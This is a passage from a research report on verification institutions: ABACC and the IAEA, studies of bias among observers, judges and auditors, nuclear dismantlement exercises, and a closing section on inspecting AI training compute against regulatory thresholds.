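During the 1980s Brazil and Argentina learned to enrich uranium in plants that no international inspector could enter. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each suspected the other might want a bomb. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify compliance. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which gave the IAEA access to all of their nuclear plants when it took effect in 1994.

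ABACC combines features of both models with mutual inspection by Argentina and Brazil. Each government appoints two members of the commission that supervises ABACC. A small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro plans the inspections, and an Argentine and a Brazilian take turns heading it. Most of the inspectors have regular jobs with their own country's nuclear authorities and work for ABACC only when it calls on them. Brazilians inspect plants in Argentina, and Argentines inspect plants in Brazil. Inspectors answer to the secretariat during an inspection, then go back to working for their governments.

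Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants, which supplies the expertise that UNSCOM got by borrowing staff. An Argentine engineer who works with enrichment at home knows what to look for in a Brazilian plant. Each country also has a direct reason to inspect carefully, because its own security depends on what its neighbour is doing. As under the INF Treaty, a country that obstructs inspectors can expect its own inspectors to be obstructed in return.

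The IAEA's role is largely to reassure other countries. Two neighbours that trust each other could agree to hide something from the rest of the world, and a clean report from ABACC alone would not rule this out. The four-party agreement therefore requires the IAEA to reach its own conclusions and both agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication. They usually inspect together and share cameras, seals and measuring instruments, but each evaluates the results for itself.

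Sharing evidence makes inspections by ABACC and the IAEA cheaper and less disruptive, but it weakens the second check. Suppose each agency would miss 20 percent of violations. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4 percent. If they relied on the same evidence and reached the same judgement in half of all cases, and their mistakes were independent in the rest, both would miss 12 percent. The IAEA's agreement with ABACC's findings is therefore less reassuring than if the agencies had worked separately.

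#### Where the two agencies differed

The IAEA and ABACC first disagreed about how far the IAEA should rely on ABACC. ABACC wanted recognition as a competent partner, while the IAEA did not want to endorse measurements it could not check. They settled much of this during the 1990s by agreeing on common procedures and equipment that both could use.

A more serious dispute concerned the enrichment plant at Resende in Brazil. Brazil had put panels around its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and said it was protecting commercial secrets. The IAEA and ABACC had already accepted panels at the Brazilian navy's smaller enrichment plant, but in 2004 the IAEA asked to see more at Resende because the plant would be much larger. That November the IAEA and Brazil agreed on a form of managed access that let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges.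 The dispute was mainly between the IAEA and Brazil, though the solution also had to work for ABACC.

ABACC also figures in the argument over the IAEA's voluntary Additional Protocol, which neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted. Supporters of ABACC say that inspection by a neighbour already provides extra assurance, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports, agreed to treat the four-party agreement as a temporary alternative to the protocol for some sensitive trade. Critics answer that ABACC doesn't give the IAEA the protocol's powers to look for secret plants. Without the protocol, the IAEA can confirm each year that declared material in the two countries has stayed in peaceful use, but it does not draw the broader conclusion that there is no undeclared material. The critics are right about the IAEA's powers, but Argentina has its own ways of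 watching Brazil and more reason than almost any other country to worry about a hidden plant there.

#### What ABACC did for trust

Trust between Argentina and Brazil began to improve before ABACC existed. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1987 President José Sarney of Brazil visited Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and the next year President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited the Brazilian navy's plant. These visits showed that both governments were already willing to reveal a good deal. ABACC might have failed if the two armies had still been in power.

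ABACC did make the openness routine. Visits between presidents depend on who holds office, but ABACC's inspectors have kept crossing the border through economic crises and under presidents who openly disliked each other. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Neither has publicly accused the other of diverting nuclear material since ABACC began work. Of the three cases, this one has the best record of the parties continuing to admit inspectors. That record is much weaker evidence of how well ABACC detects violations, because nobody has discovered any.

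Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine will be a harder test. The four-party agreement lets a country apply special procedures to nuclear fuel in a submarine, where ordinary inspections could reveal military secrets. Brazil began discussing these procedures with the IAEA in 2022, and ABACC has taken part in the talks. The procedures will have to hide the submarine's design from both Argentine and IAEA inspectors while letting both agencies account for the uranium.

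## Statistical comparisons of delegates and independent experts

The comparisons within Iraq, North Korea, and Brazil and Argentina cover only six monitoring bodies, so chance could explain many of the differences between them. Statistical studies can cover more cases, but in arms control they have mostly counted states' written rules, because inspectors produce few reports that anyone can check. Elections, human rights reviews, courts and sports competitions produce hundreds or thousands of judgements, which makes it easier to study how governments influence the people who make them.

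### Counting the rules in treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms-control agreements. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. One treaty can contain several mechanisms.

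International bodies supplied the inspectors for just under half (47.4 percent) of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, but for only 4.9 percent in bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspected each other. These percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, 99 in total.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, many states can't easily organise mutual inspections. Two states need two inspection arrangements, one in each direction, but 190 states would need 35,910. Second, governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The second reason may be true, but counting treaty provisions can't test it, because the treaties don't record how governments reacted to any report.

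The analysis also found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals at nuclear plants, and the test-ban organisation's monitoring network has 337 facilities. With so few mechanisms, though, a single case could change the ratio noticeably. For example, if 7 of 21 mechanisms with international inspectors and 3 of 78 others used remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7, but if 4 of the 78 did, it would be 6.5.

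Rival governments also watched each other remotely with their own satellites. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such "national technical means" come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The difference in remote monitoring may therefore partly reflect who owned the equipment. It may also reflect what the treaties limited, since a camera is more useful in a uranium store than on a mobile missile.

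The analysis can't compare commissions of delegates with single administrators. It groups inspectors by whether they come from the parties, a body the treaty creates or an existing organisation. A commission of delegates and an independent inspectorate could both fall into the second group. The Korean and Vietnamese commissions also predate the period it covers.

### Scoring verification on paper

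In September 2026 the centre published a second analysis, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 using six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Two others have a weight of 1.5: whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means have lower weights because Wan and colleagues regard them as institutional features that don't directly verify anything.

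| Agreement | Score | Who may inspect or observe |
|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons, 1991) | 58.69 | The parties |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons, 2010) | 56.84 | The parties |
| INF Treaty (ground-launched missiles, 1987) | 53.74 | The parties |
| JCPOA (Iran's nuclear programme, 2015) | 48.82 | The IAEA |
| Open Skies (observation flights, 1992) | 36.47 | The parties |
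| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 | No standing inspectors |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 | The parties |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.82 | The parties |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow were equally able and willing to demand strict checks of each other. They conclude that multilateral negotiations produce weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

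The score can't show that inspection by the parties works better than an independent inspectorate, because it gives independence so little weight. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the two lighter weights are 0.75 each, the weights would add up to 8.5, and a treaty would gain at most 9 points out of 100 for having independent inspectors. The centre's online tool lets readers choose other weights, which could change the ranking.

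The score also measures only the rules on paper, not how accurate the inspectors were. The Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35 even though it lets the parties' observers enter every area at any time. The INF Treaty scores 53.74, but the right to inspect under it ended in 2001, long before the dispute over the Russian cruise missile. The Biological Weapons Convention fits the expected pattern better, since it had no inspectors to look for the large secret programme that the Soviet Union ran in breach of it. Both analyses came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, so they are best read as first explorations of the data.

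### How much authority states hand over

Older research measures how much power states give an agency. *Measuring Delegation* (Brown 2009) adds up points for ten features, covering what an agency may do, how freely it may act, and how much money and staff it has. On monitoring, for example, an agency earns one point each for choosing when, where and how intrusively to inspect, and for analysing the data. It also earns one point if only a member state can trigger a special investigation, two if the agency itself can, and three if an outsider can.

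Staffing is worth up to three points. An agency gets one point if governments have not lent it most of its professional staff and one if it recruits independently. It gets half a point if appointments don't need the approval of the members as a group, and another half if they don't need the approval of individual governments. UNMOVIC would get the first point, but UNSCOM would not because it relied on inspectors lent by governments.

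Brown applied the index to the IAEA and the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. The IAEA's points add up to 16.85 for 1958 and 28.65 for 1998, although the totals he gives in his text are about a point lower. Four of the extra points came from stronger monitoring powers and three from a larger role in shaping policy. The fund's total rose from 11.36 in 1948 to 27.46 in 2005, close to the IAEA's level, but far more of its points came from its budget, so organisations with similar totals can be very different.

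A higher score doesn't mean better detection. The IAEA's score rose from 20.60 in 1970 to 23.17 in 1990, while Iraq was building a nuclear programme that inspectors did not discover until 1991. The agency also earned points for its right to start special inspections, which it has rarely used.

Brown then tested whether powerful states drive delegation, using 46 years of data on the IAEA. The agency's powers grew as the American share of world power declined, the opposite of what one would expect if the agency simply served the United States. But the test covered only one agency, and two long trends can move in opposite directions without one causing the other. The number of states with nuclear weapons programmes didn't explain the growth in the agency's powers.

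*Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation to an independent body, which resembles the single-inspector model, from pooling, in which states make decisions together, as in a commission that decides by majority vote. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 international organisations on both for each year from 1950 to 2010. These data could show when states prefer one to the other, but a researcher would need separate evidence of whether the organisations' reports were correct.

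### Observers who approve bad elections

Election observers produce more public verdicts than weapons inspectors do. According to International IDEA's *The Good, the Bad*, outsiders monitor about 80 to 85 percent of elections in countries that are not established democracies. Some observers come from intergovernmental organisations, such as the Organization of American States, and others from private groups.

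In *D-Minus Elections* (2009), the political scientist Judith Kelley used 591 observation missions to study why observers sometimes endorse badly flawed elections. After accounting for the kind and severity of the problems at each election, she found that verdicts also reflected the interests of the observer organisations' member states or donors, and concerns such as encouraging democracy and avoiding violence. An inspector who fears a war may similarly hesitate to report a violation.

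Intergovernmental and private observers behaved differently, but neither group judged elections on quality alone. Private groups don't take orders from a board of states, but they need money and future invitations. Kelley's *Election Observers and Their Biases* combined the global data with case studies to identify these tendencies more systematically than earlier critics had.

Zimbabwe's presidential election of March 2002 shows that the type of organisation isn't enough to predict its observers' verdict. Observers from the Organisation of African Unity called the election transparent, credible, free and fair. Commonwealth observers said conditions had not allowed voters to express their will freely. Both were organisations of governments, and several African states belonged to both.

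The main weakness of Kelley's comparison is that researchers learn about an election's problems partly from observers and other outside reports. If everyone missed a skilful fraud, researchers would record a good election and count any endorsement of it as correct. Organisations also choose which elections to attend, so those that avoid the worst ones may look more accurate than they would if they attended every election.

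### Reviews by governments and by experts

The United Nations reviews human rights in two ways that resemble the choice between delegates and independent experts. In the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, governments examine each other's records and make recommendations. The treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, elected by states, that examine how governments carry out particular human rights treaties. The experts adopt their recommendations by consensus. In the state-run review, each recommendation carries the name of the country that made it, so the review avoids the worst problem of a commission whose members must agree on a joint text.

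Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, surveyed people involved in the state-run review and the expert committees, and interviewed 40 of them. Half of the respondents thought the state-run review gave an accurate overview of countries' human rights records to a large extent or completely. A substantial majority thought the same of the expert committees, while about a quarter thought the committees' overview was accurate only to some extent. One interviewee suggested removing the names from the reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respected human rights more. The interviewee expected readers to be able to tell from the experts' reports but not from the governments'.

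Governments did better than the experts at applying pressure. Most respondents thought the state-run review put countries under considerable pressure from other governments and the public, while most thought the expert committees created little or no public pressure. *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review* (Carraro 2017) found that politics was perceived to have only negative effects on the expert committees but some useful effects in the state-run review.

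These studies measure opinions, and some respondents were judging their own work. In Carraro's 2019 survey, 77 percent of expert committee members said the committees made practical recommendations to a large extent or completely, compared with 53 percent of diplomats. A majority of diplomats gave the state-run review the same rating. Much of the experts' advantage on this question may therefore come from their ratings of their own work. Diplomats had a similar reason to favour the state-run review, since they act as both reviewers and representatives of the reviewed states.

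Running both systems can also help governments that want to avoid scrutiny. According to Leiden University's *When recommendations collide*, they can point to contradictions between UN recommendations as evidence that the recommendations are biased or optional.

#### What allies do with their own names on the record

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, studied 41,066 recommendations that governments wrote in the state-run review's first 20 sessions. They rated severity from 1, for praise or a request for minimal change, to 3, for a demand that a country change its behaviour. Countries accepted 96 percent of the mildest recommendations but only 56 percent of the most severe.

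Governments made milder recommendations to countries with which they had close ties. When two countries were one standard deviation closer in their UN voting, their recommendations to each other were on average 0.13 points less severe. This is equivalent to changing about one in every eight recommendations from severe to general. A formal military alliance lowered severity by only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. Donors were also milder towards the countries they supported. The estimates imply that a donor that gave a tenth of its foreign aid to one country would be about 0.06 to 0.08 points milder towards it.

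Tunisia's 2008 review shows how much these averages can hide. More than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke congratulated Tunisia on its human rights record. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy, and France, the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and free speech. Tunisians overthrew their authoritarian president less than three years later.

But military allies still made 1,454 recommendations to each other at the highest level of severity, and weapons suppliers made 339 to their customers. Countries were also more likely to accept criticism from friends. With subject and severity held constant, a country was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a state one standard deviation closer to it in UN voting. For the most severe recommendations, the difference was 8 points. This fits the theory that a warning is more believable when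 its source had a reason not to give it.

Another possible explanation is that a friendly government asks privately what the other country would accept and then recommends that. The severity scale is too coarse to rule this out, since a request to change a minor law and one to release political prisoners could both score 3. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to carry it out. The non-profit organisation UPR Info, which Terman and Voeten cite, found that countries had at least partly carried out 48 percent of accepted recommendations after about two and a half years, compared with 19 percent of the others. Some of that gap probably exists because governments accept what they already planned to do.

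The Universal Periodic Review was still useful overall despite favouritism between friendly states. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that countries with worse records on civil and political rights generally received more recommendations, in every region and after allowing for other factors. Countries with worse records on women's rights also received more recommendations on that subject. Such a review is more likely to be useful when many governments speak and readers can see who said what. A commission with three or four members has fewer others to offset one that protects an ally.

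### Judges and their own countries

International courts allow a more direct test of bias towards one's own government, because the judge from the accused state often sits on the case. At the European Court of Human Rights, governments nominate three candidates for each judgeship and an assembly of national parliamentarians elects one. In 2008 Erik Voeten examined the judges' dissenting votes and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but no systematic favouritism towards culturally or politically similar countries. Judges from formerly communist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments.

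Until 2010, judges on the European Court of Human Rights served renewable six-year terms. A judge who wanted another term needed their government's support, and so might be tempted to rule in its favor. A reform that year introduced single nine-year terms. Inspectors who depend on a government for their next job face the same temptation.

One judge who is loyal to their own government does limited damage on a panel that decides by majority. Suppose seven judges each recognise a real violation 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. A majority will recognise it in about 97 percent of cases. If one of the seven always protects the accused government, the figure falls to about 90 percent.

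Voeten's method depends on disagreements among judges, so it provides no evidence about bias when they all make the same mistake and vote unanimously. Judges from formerly communist countries may also have been responding to stronger cases against those countries, and researchers can only partly control for the strength of a case.

A 2006 study of figure skating and ski jumping judges by the economist Eric Zitzewitz comes closer to comparing methods of appointment. In both sports, judges gave athletes from their own countries higher marks than the other judges on the panel did. The other judges partly compensated for this in ski jumping, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and support each other's athletes in blocs.

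National federations chose the figure skating judges, and the more biased judges were more likely to judge at the Olympics. A central body chose the ski jumping judges, and the more biased ones were less likely to judge there. The federations thus seem to have rewarded loyalty, while the central body seems to have penalised it. The judges in both sports were experts, so expertise alone didn't make them impartial.

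A figure skating scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics made the problem public. Five of the nine judges placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian one. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that the head of her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians, though she later retracted this. The organisers gave the Canadians a gold medal as well.

Voting rules can limit the influence of one biased judge but may fail against two. Ski jumping has five judges and discards the highest and lowest style marks for each jump. If four judges give 18 points and a biased one gives 19.5, the remaining marks average 18, so the bias has no effect. If two judges agree to give 19.5, the remaining three marks average 18.5. A monitoring commission whose members protect each other's allies would create the same problem.

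After the scandal, the International Skating Union began to hide which judge gave which mark, hoping to make deals between judges harder to enforce. In a later study (2014), Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a judge from one's own country increased slightly after the change. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to catch a biased judge, which is an argument for publishing the names of members who dissent from a monitoring report. The evidence is limited because the union changed other rules at the same time. Ski jumping and figure skating also differ in more than how they choose judges, since part of a ski jumper's score is based on measured distance.

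### National bias and violations nobody sees

People often favour their own country or its friends, but how much depends on who controls their careers and whether others can see their choices. These findings support central hiring, non-renewable terms and public dissents. They give less reason to assume that independent experts will be unbiased, since private election observers need to please their donors, and figure skating experts favoured their compatriots.

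These studies mainly show how people judge evidence they already have. A weapons inspector must first find the evidence, and none of the studies measures how well anyone detects hidden violations. Figure skating judges all watch the same performance, and people who believe they are victims bring cases to the human rights court. Terman and Voeten note that the state-run review rarely reveals abuses that were not already known. Election observers sometimes uncover fraud, but nobody has a complete list of the frauds they missed.

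A direct comparison would need many violations that researchers could confirm independently. Suppose that commissions detect 60 percent of violations and independent inspectorates detect 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of finding this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 violations for each model. Arms control has far fewer than 160 confirmed cases. Any comparison would also have to account for states' choice of monitors.

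If two inspectorates worked separately in the same places, comparing their findings could give a rough estimate of the share of violations each detects, even without a complete list. Suppose one finds 20 violations, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that it detects about 67 percent of violations and that there are about 30 in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But the method requires the two searches to be independent, and those of ABACC and the IAEA are not. It also can't account for violations hidden too well for either inspectorate to find.

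## Experiments and rehearsed inspections

Estimating how many violations an inspector misses is much easier when someone else measures the same thing soon afterwards. Economists studying factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat arranged such repeat measurements, and also chose at random which factories had to accept an inspector they hadn't picked. In arms control, several governments have rehearsed inspections with mock warheads. These rehearsals show how inspectors and hosts behave, but give much weaker evidence of accuracy.

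### Who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures what the plant releases into the air and water. The same firm can audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can ban auditors who file false reports.

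*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably made up some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. At 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

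- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants from both groups. Those readings give the following estimates for all pollutants together.

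| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Highest possible detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The new arrangements therefore removed about 81 percent of the false reports of compliance. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two. Auditors hired by the plants reported 15.5 percent of readings as over the limit, when 44.3 percent were. Even if every violation they reported was real, they caught only 35 percent of the total. The true detection rates could be lower in both groups, and some readings may have differed because pollution changed between visits.

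Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant where the researchers had assigned and paid it, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The Gujarat results suggest that an inspector's terms of employment can make a large difference, although Soviet negotiators argued in 1961 that no administrator could be neutral.

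The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

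The change in who appoints and pays the inspector is the most relevant to the choice between a commission of delegates and a single administrator. The new system resembled an independent inspectorate that assigns its own staff and pays them from a common budget. But the old system was worse than most commissions, because the inspected party chose the only inspector, whereas in Korea each side nominated half of the neutral commission. A commission could also adopt parts of the new system, for example by drawing lots to decide which members' officers visit a site and sending a second team to repeat some of the work, though the officers' own governments would still control their careers.

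The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from appointment alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered, though this evidence is weaker because the bonus wasn't randomised. An inspectorate that hires its own staff but never checks their work should probably expect a smaller benefit than Gujarat's.

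The auditors in Gujarat also had advantages that international inspectors lack. They measured known chimneys and drains and didn't have to search for hidden ones. The regulator could punish plants severely, and had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of them in the year before the study. States can turn inspectors away, as Iran has done, and often face no such penalty.

### Britain and Norway swap roles

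Inspectors who verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead usually can't look at the warhead, because its design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build one. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working on ways to inspect under these conditions.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an exercise held in Norway in June 2009, in which the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britons played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

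Torland supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took every measurement while the inspectors watched. The inspectors added glitter to Torland's adhesive seals and photographed the random pattern it made. They later compared the photographs on their own computers, so that Torland couldn't replace a seal unnoticed.

The two countries had also jointly designed an "information barrier", a radiation detector that hides its readings. It shows a green light if a sealed container holds the declared material and a red light if it doesn't, then deletes the data. Each country built one of the two prototypes. Joint design was essential because people will accept the result only if they trust the detector.

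This device partly addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspections can reveal too much. If both sides trust it, they may depend less on an inspectorate to keep secrets. But nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering during the exercise, although a real inspection would require it.

At the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the dismantling process, and the hosts were satisfied that their secrets were safe, despite what their governments called "obvious weaknesses". Some seals had peeled off painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. No measurement could prove that the object was a real bomb of the declared type to begin with. The teams had also become friendlier during the week, which may have added to their confidence.

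The next exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went much less smoothly. The British were the hosts and the Norwegians were the inspectors. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts wouldn't share building plans or discuss how the container was made. The inspectors couldn't work out how somebody might smuggle material out, or judge whether their seals and detector would work.

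The 2010 exercise covered only a preliminary visit to a different site, so the hosts' attitude may not explain all of the change. But it suggests that managed access can leave inspectors with very little even when two friendly governments want the inspection to succeed. A single administrator would have had the same trouble without the plans. The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit, so that less depends on how cooperative the host is that day.

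### Trust without evidence

The early exercises left the two governments unsure what "high confidence" meant when inspectors could see so little. To study this, they worked with King's College London on role-play exercises in Norway. By April 2015 they had held six, with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors that might affect trust, then observed how the inspectors' assessments changed. They drew their data from questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and comments made during play.

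The study defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a positive expectation about someone's intentions. A government can trust another completely with no way to detect cheating, or distrust it completely and still be sure it would notice. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that familiarity between hosts and inspectors can lead people to mistake trust for confidence. This could have happened in 2009, when the teams got on well and the procedures had obvious gaps.

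In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) used the six exercises to examine the role of trust when inspectors can't have full information. Their data are qualitative, so they can help explain how inspectors reach a judgement but can't provide detection or false-alarm rates. Students also don't face the main pressure on a delegate, which is a government that wants a particular answer.

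### Inspectors from many countries

In October 2017 Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held a larger exercise, LETTERPRESS, at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017)). Its organisers called it the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament. The players practised keeping track of mock weapons in storage and transport, working under managed access, and checking whether the site's declaration was complete, according to a statement on Sweden Abroad, the website of Sweden's embassies.

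Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* quotes the four governments as saying in 2019 that they had learned lessons about how multilateral inspection teams function. Their statement doesn't show whether a mixed team detects more than a national one. The four countries are also close partners, so their nationals had less reason to disagree than the Poles and Canadians in Vietnam.

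Germany and France organised two exercises called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. The first, in September 2019, focused on procedures. People from 11 countries served as inspectors, hosts or evaluators (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck et al., 2020).

The second NuDiVe exercise, in April 2022, added more advanced instruments, and its inspectors in the end refused to confirm that the dismantling had gone properly. The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a scenario in which a fictional country, Ipindovia, had agreed to reduce its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. The inspectors belonged to an international body with staff from both nuclear-armed and other states, which made the exercise closer to an independent inspectorate than the British-Norwegian exercises had been. The hosts dismantled the mock warhead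 out of sight. The inspectors checked the room for radioactive material before and after, and tracked the containers going in and out.

Institutions in the United States, Japan and Germany lent instruments and sent people to operate them. These operators formally belonged to the host team and wore its red shirts. The inspectors sometimes couldn't tell who was there to run a machine and who was there to watch them, and they complained that the hosts had too many people in the room.

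On the fourth day, the hosts proposed moving the container of nuclear material to another room before sealing it, because they wrongly thought the procedure required equipment there. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked the new room for hidden radioactive material, and only one inspector watched the sealing. One of the two cameras failed for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and the hosts brought in a replacement that nobody had declared safe to use.

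The inspectors concluded that they couldn't rule out that some of the material had been removed. They wouldn't rely entirely on their colleagues' account, since a colleague might have been distracted, threatened or bribed. The hosts replied that an inspector had stood beside the container throughout and that nothing could have gone missing. They asked the treaty's commission to examine the incident. As at the IAEA, the inspectors recorded what they could establish and left the judgement to a separate body.

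If the hosts were right, the inspectors did not confirm an honest dismantling. They had not made a false accusation, but governments could still have treated their report as one, as many did with UNSCOM's list of unexplained weapons in 1999.

The evaluators mostly blamed poor preparation, weak communication with team leaders and confusing instructions. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and some participants were new to the subject. The evaluators also said that an inspector should never work alone, but the hosts wanted as few people as possible near the material. An independent inspectorate could meet that rule with two inspectors, while a commission whose members all insist on seeing for themselves might need three or four.

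NuDiVe 2022 also showed a risk in sharing equipment. The inspectors asked the hosts to copy files onto a storage device that the inspectors had brought. The hosts agreed, but nobody had checked the device, which could have carried software to alter the evidence. Good relations had again made people less careful, although the mood worsened as the week went on.

These exercises give some reason to think that people of many nationalities can work as one inspection team, but they haven't tested this with people from rival states. The Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons of mass destruction, lists participants in the 2019 NuDiVe exercise from countries including Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States. It lists none from Russia or China.

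### What a direct test would need

Neither the Gujarat experiment nor these rehearsals compares a commission of delegates with a single administrator. LETTERPRESS comes closest to making that comparison possible, because its planners wanted an exercise they could repeat, according to Smartt in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*. Organisers could tell the hosts to hide material in half the runs. They could then assign teams at random to write a joint report, report each member's findings separately, or submit a report signed only by their leader, and count the missed violations and false alarms under each arrangement. To imitate real delegates, some players would also need secret instructions and a reward for following them.

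A handful of runs wouldn't be enough to show that one rule works better than another. Suppose all three teams under one rule found the hidden material and all three under another missed it. If the rule made no difference, three successes among six teams would still be divided this way by chance 1 time in 20. Less clear-cut results would be easy to explain as luck.

Such exercises also leave out the governments and voters who must decide whether to believe a report. A survey experiment could address this by giving people the same finding and randomly attributing it to their own government's inspectors, a rival's or an international body. It would measure which inspectors people believe, and those may not be the most accurate ones.

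## What an inspector of AI training compute would have to check

The inspectors in the nuclear rehearsals followed a single object that both teams knew was there. An inspector of training compute would mostly look at legal chips doing legal work, and would have to establish how much of one kind of work those chips did. How hard this is depends on what the agreement requires.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, describes a possible rule for the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any AI training run above a stated number of operations, and let it be monitored. This would give each country warning of what the other is building, without limiting what either may build. The rule depends on both countries wanting this warning more than they want to surprise each other, which may not be true of a country that expects a small lead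 to become permanent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board stresses that self-reporting can't replace external oversight, so declarations alone would not be enough.

### How quickly a cluster reaches the threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Some researchers want to raise this to 10^26, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes. The earlier calculation of training compute, turned round, gives the time that a cluster needs to reach a threshold:

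time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of top speed in use. With the same figures as before, 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 percent utilisation, the times are as follows.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
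| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

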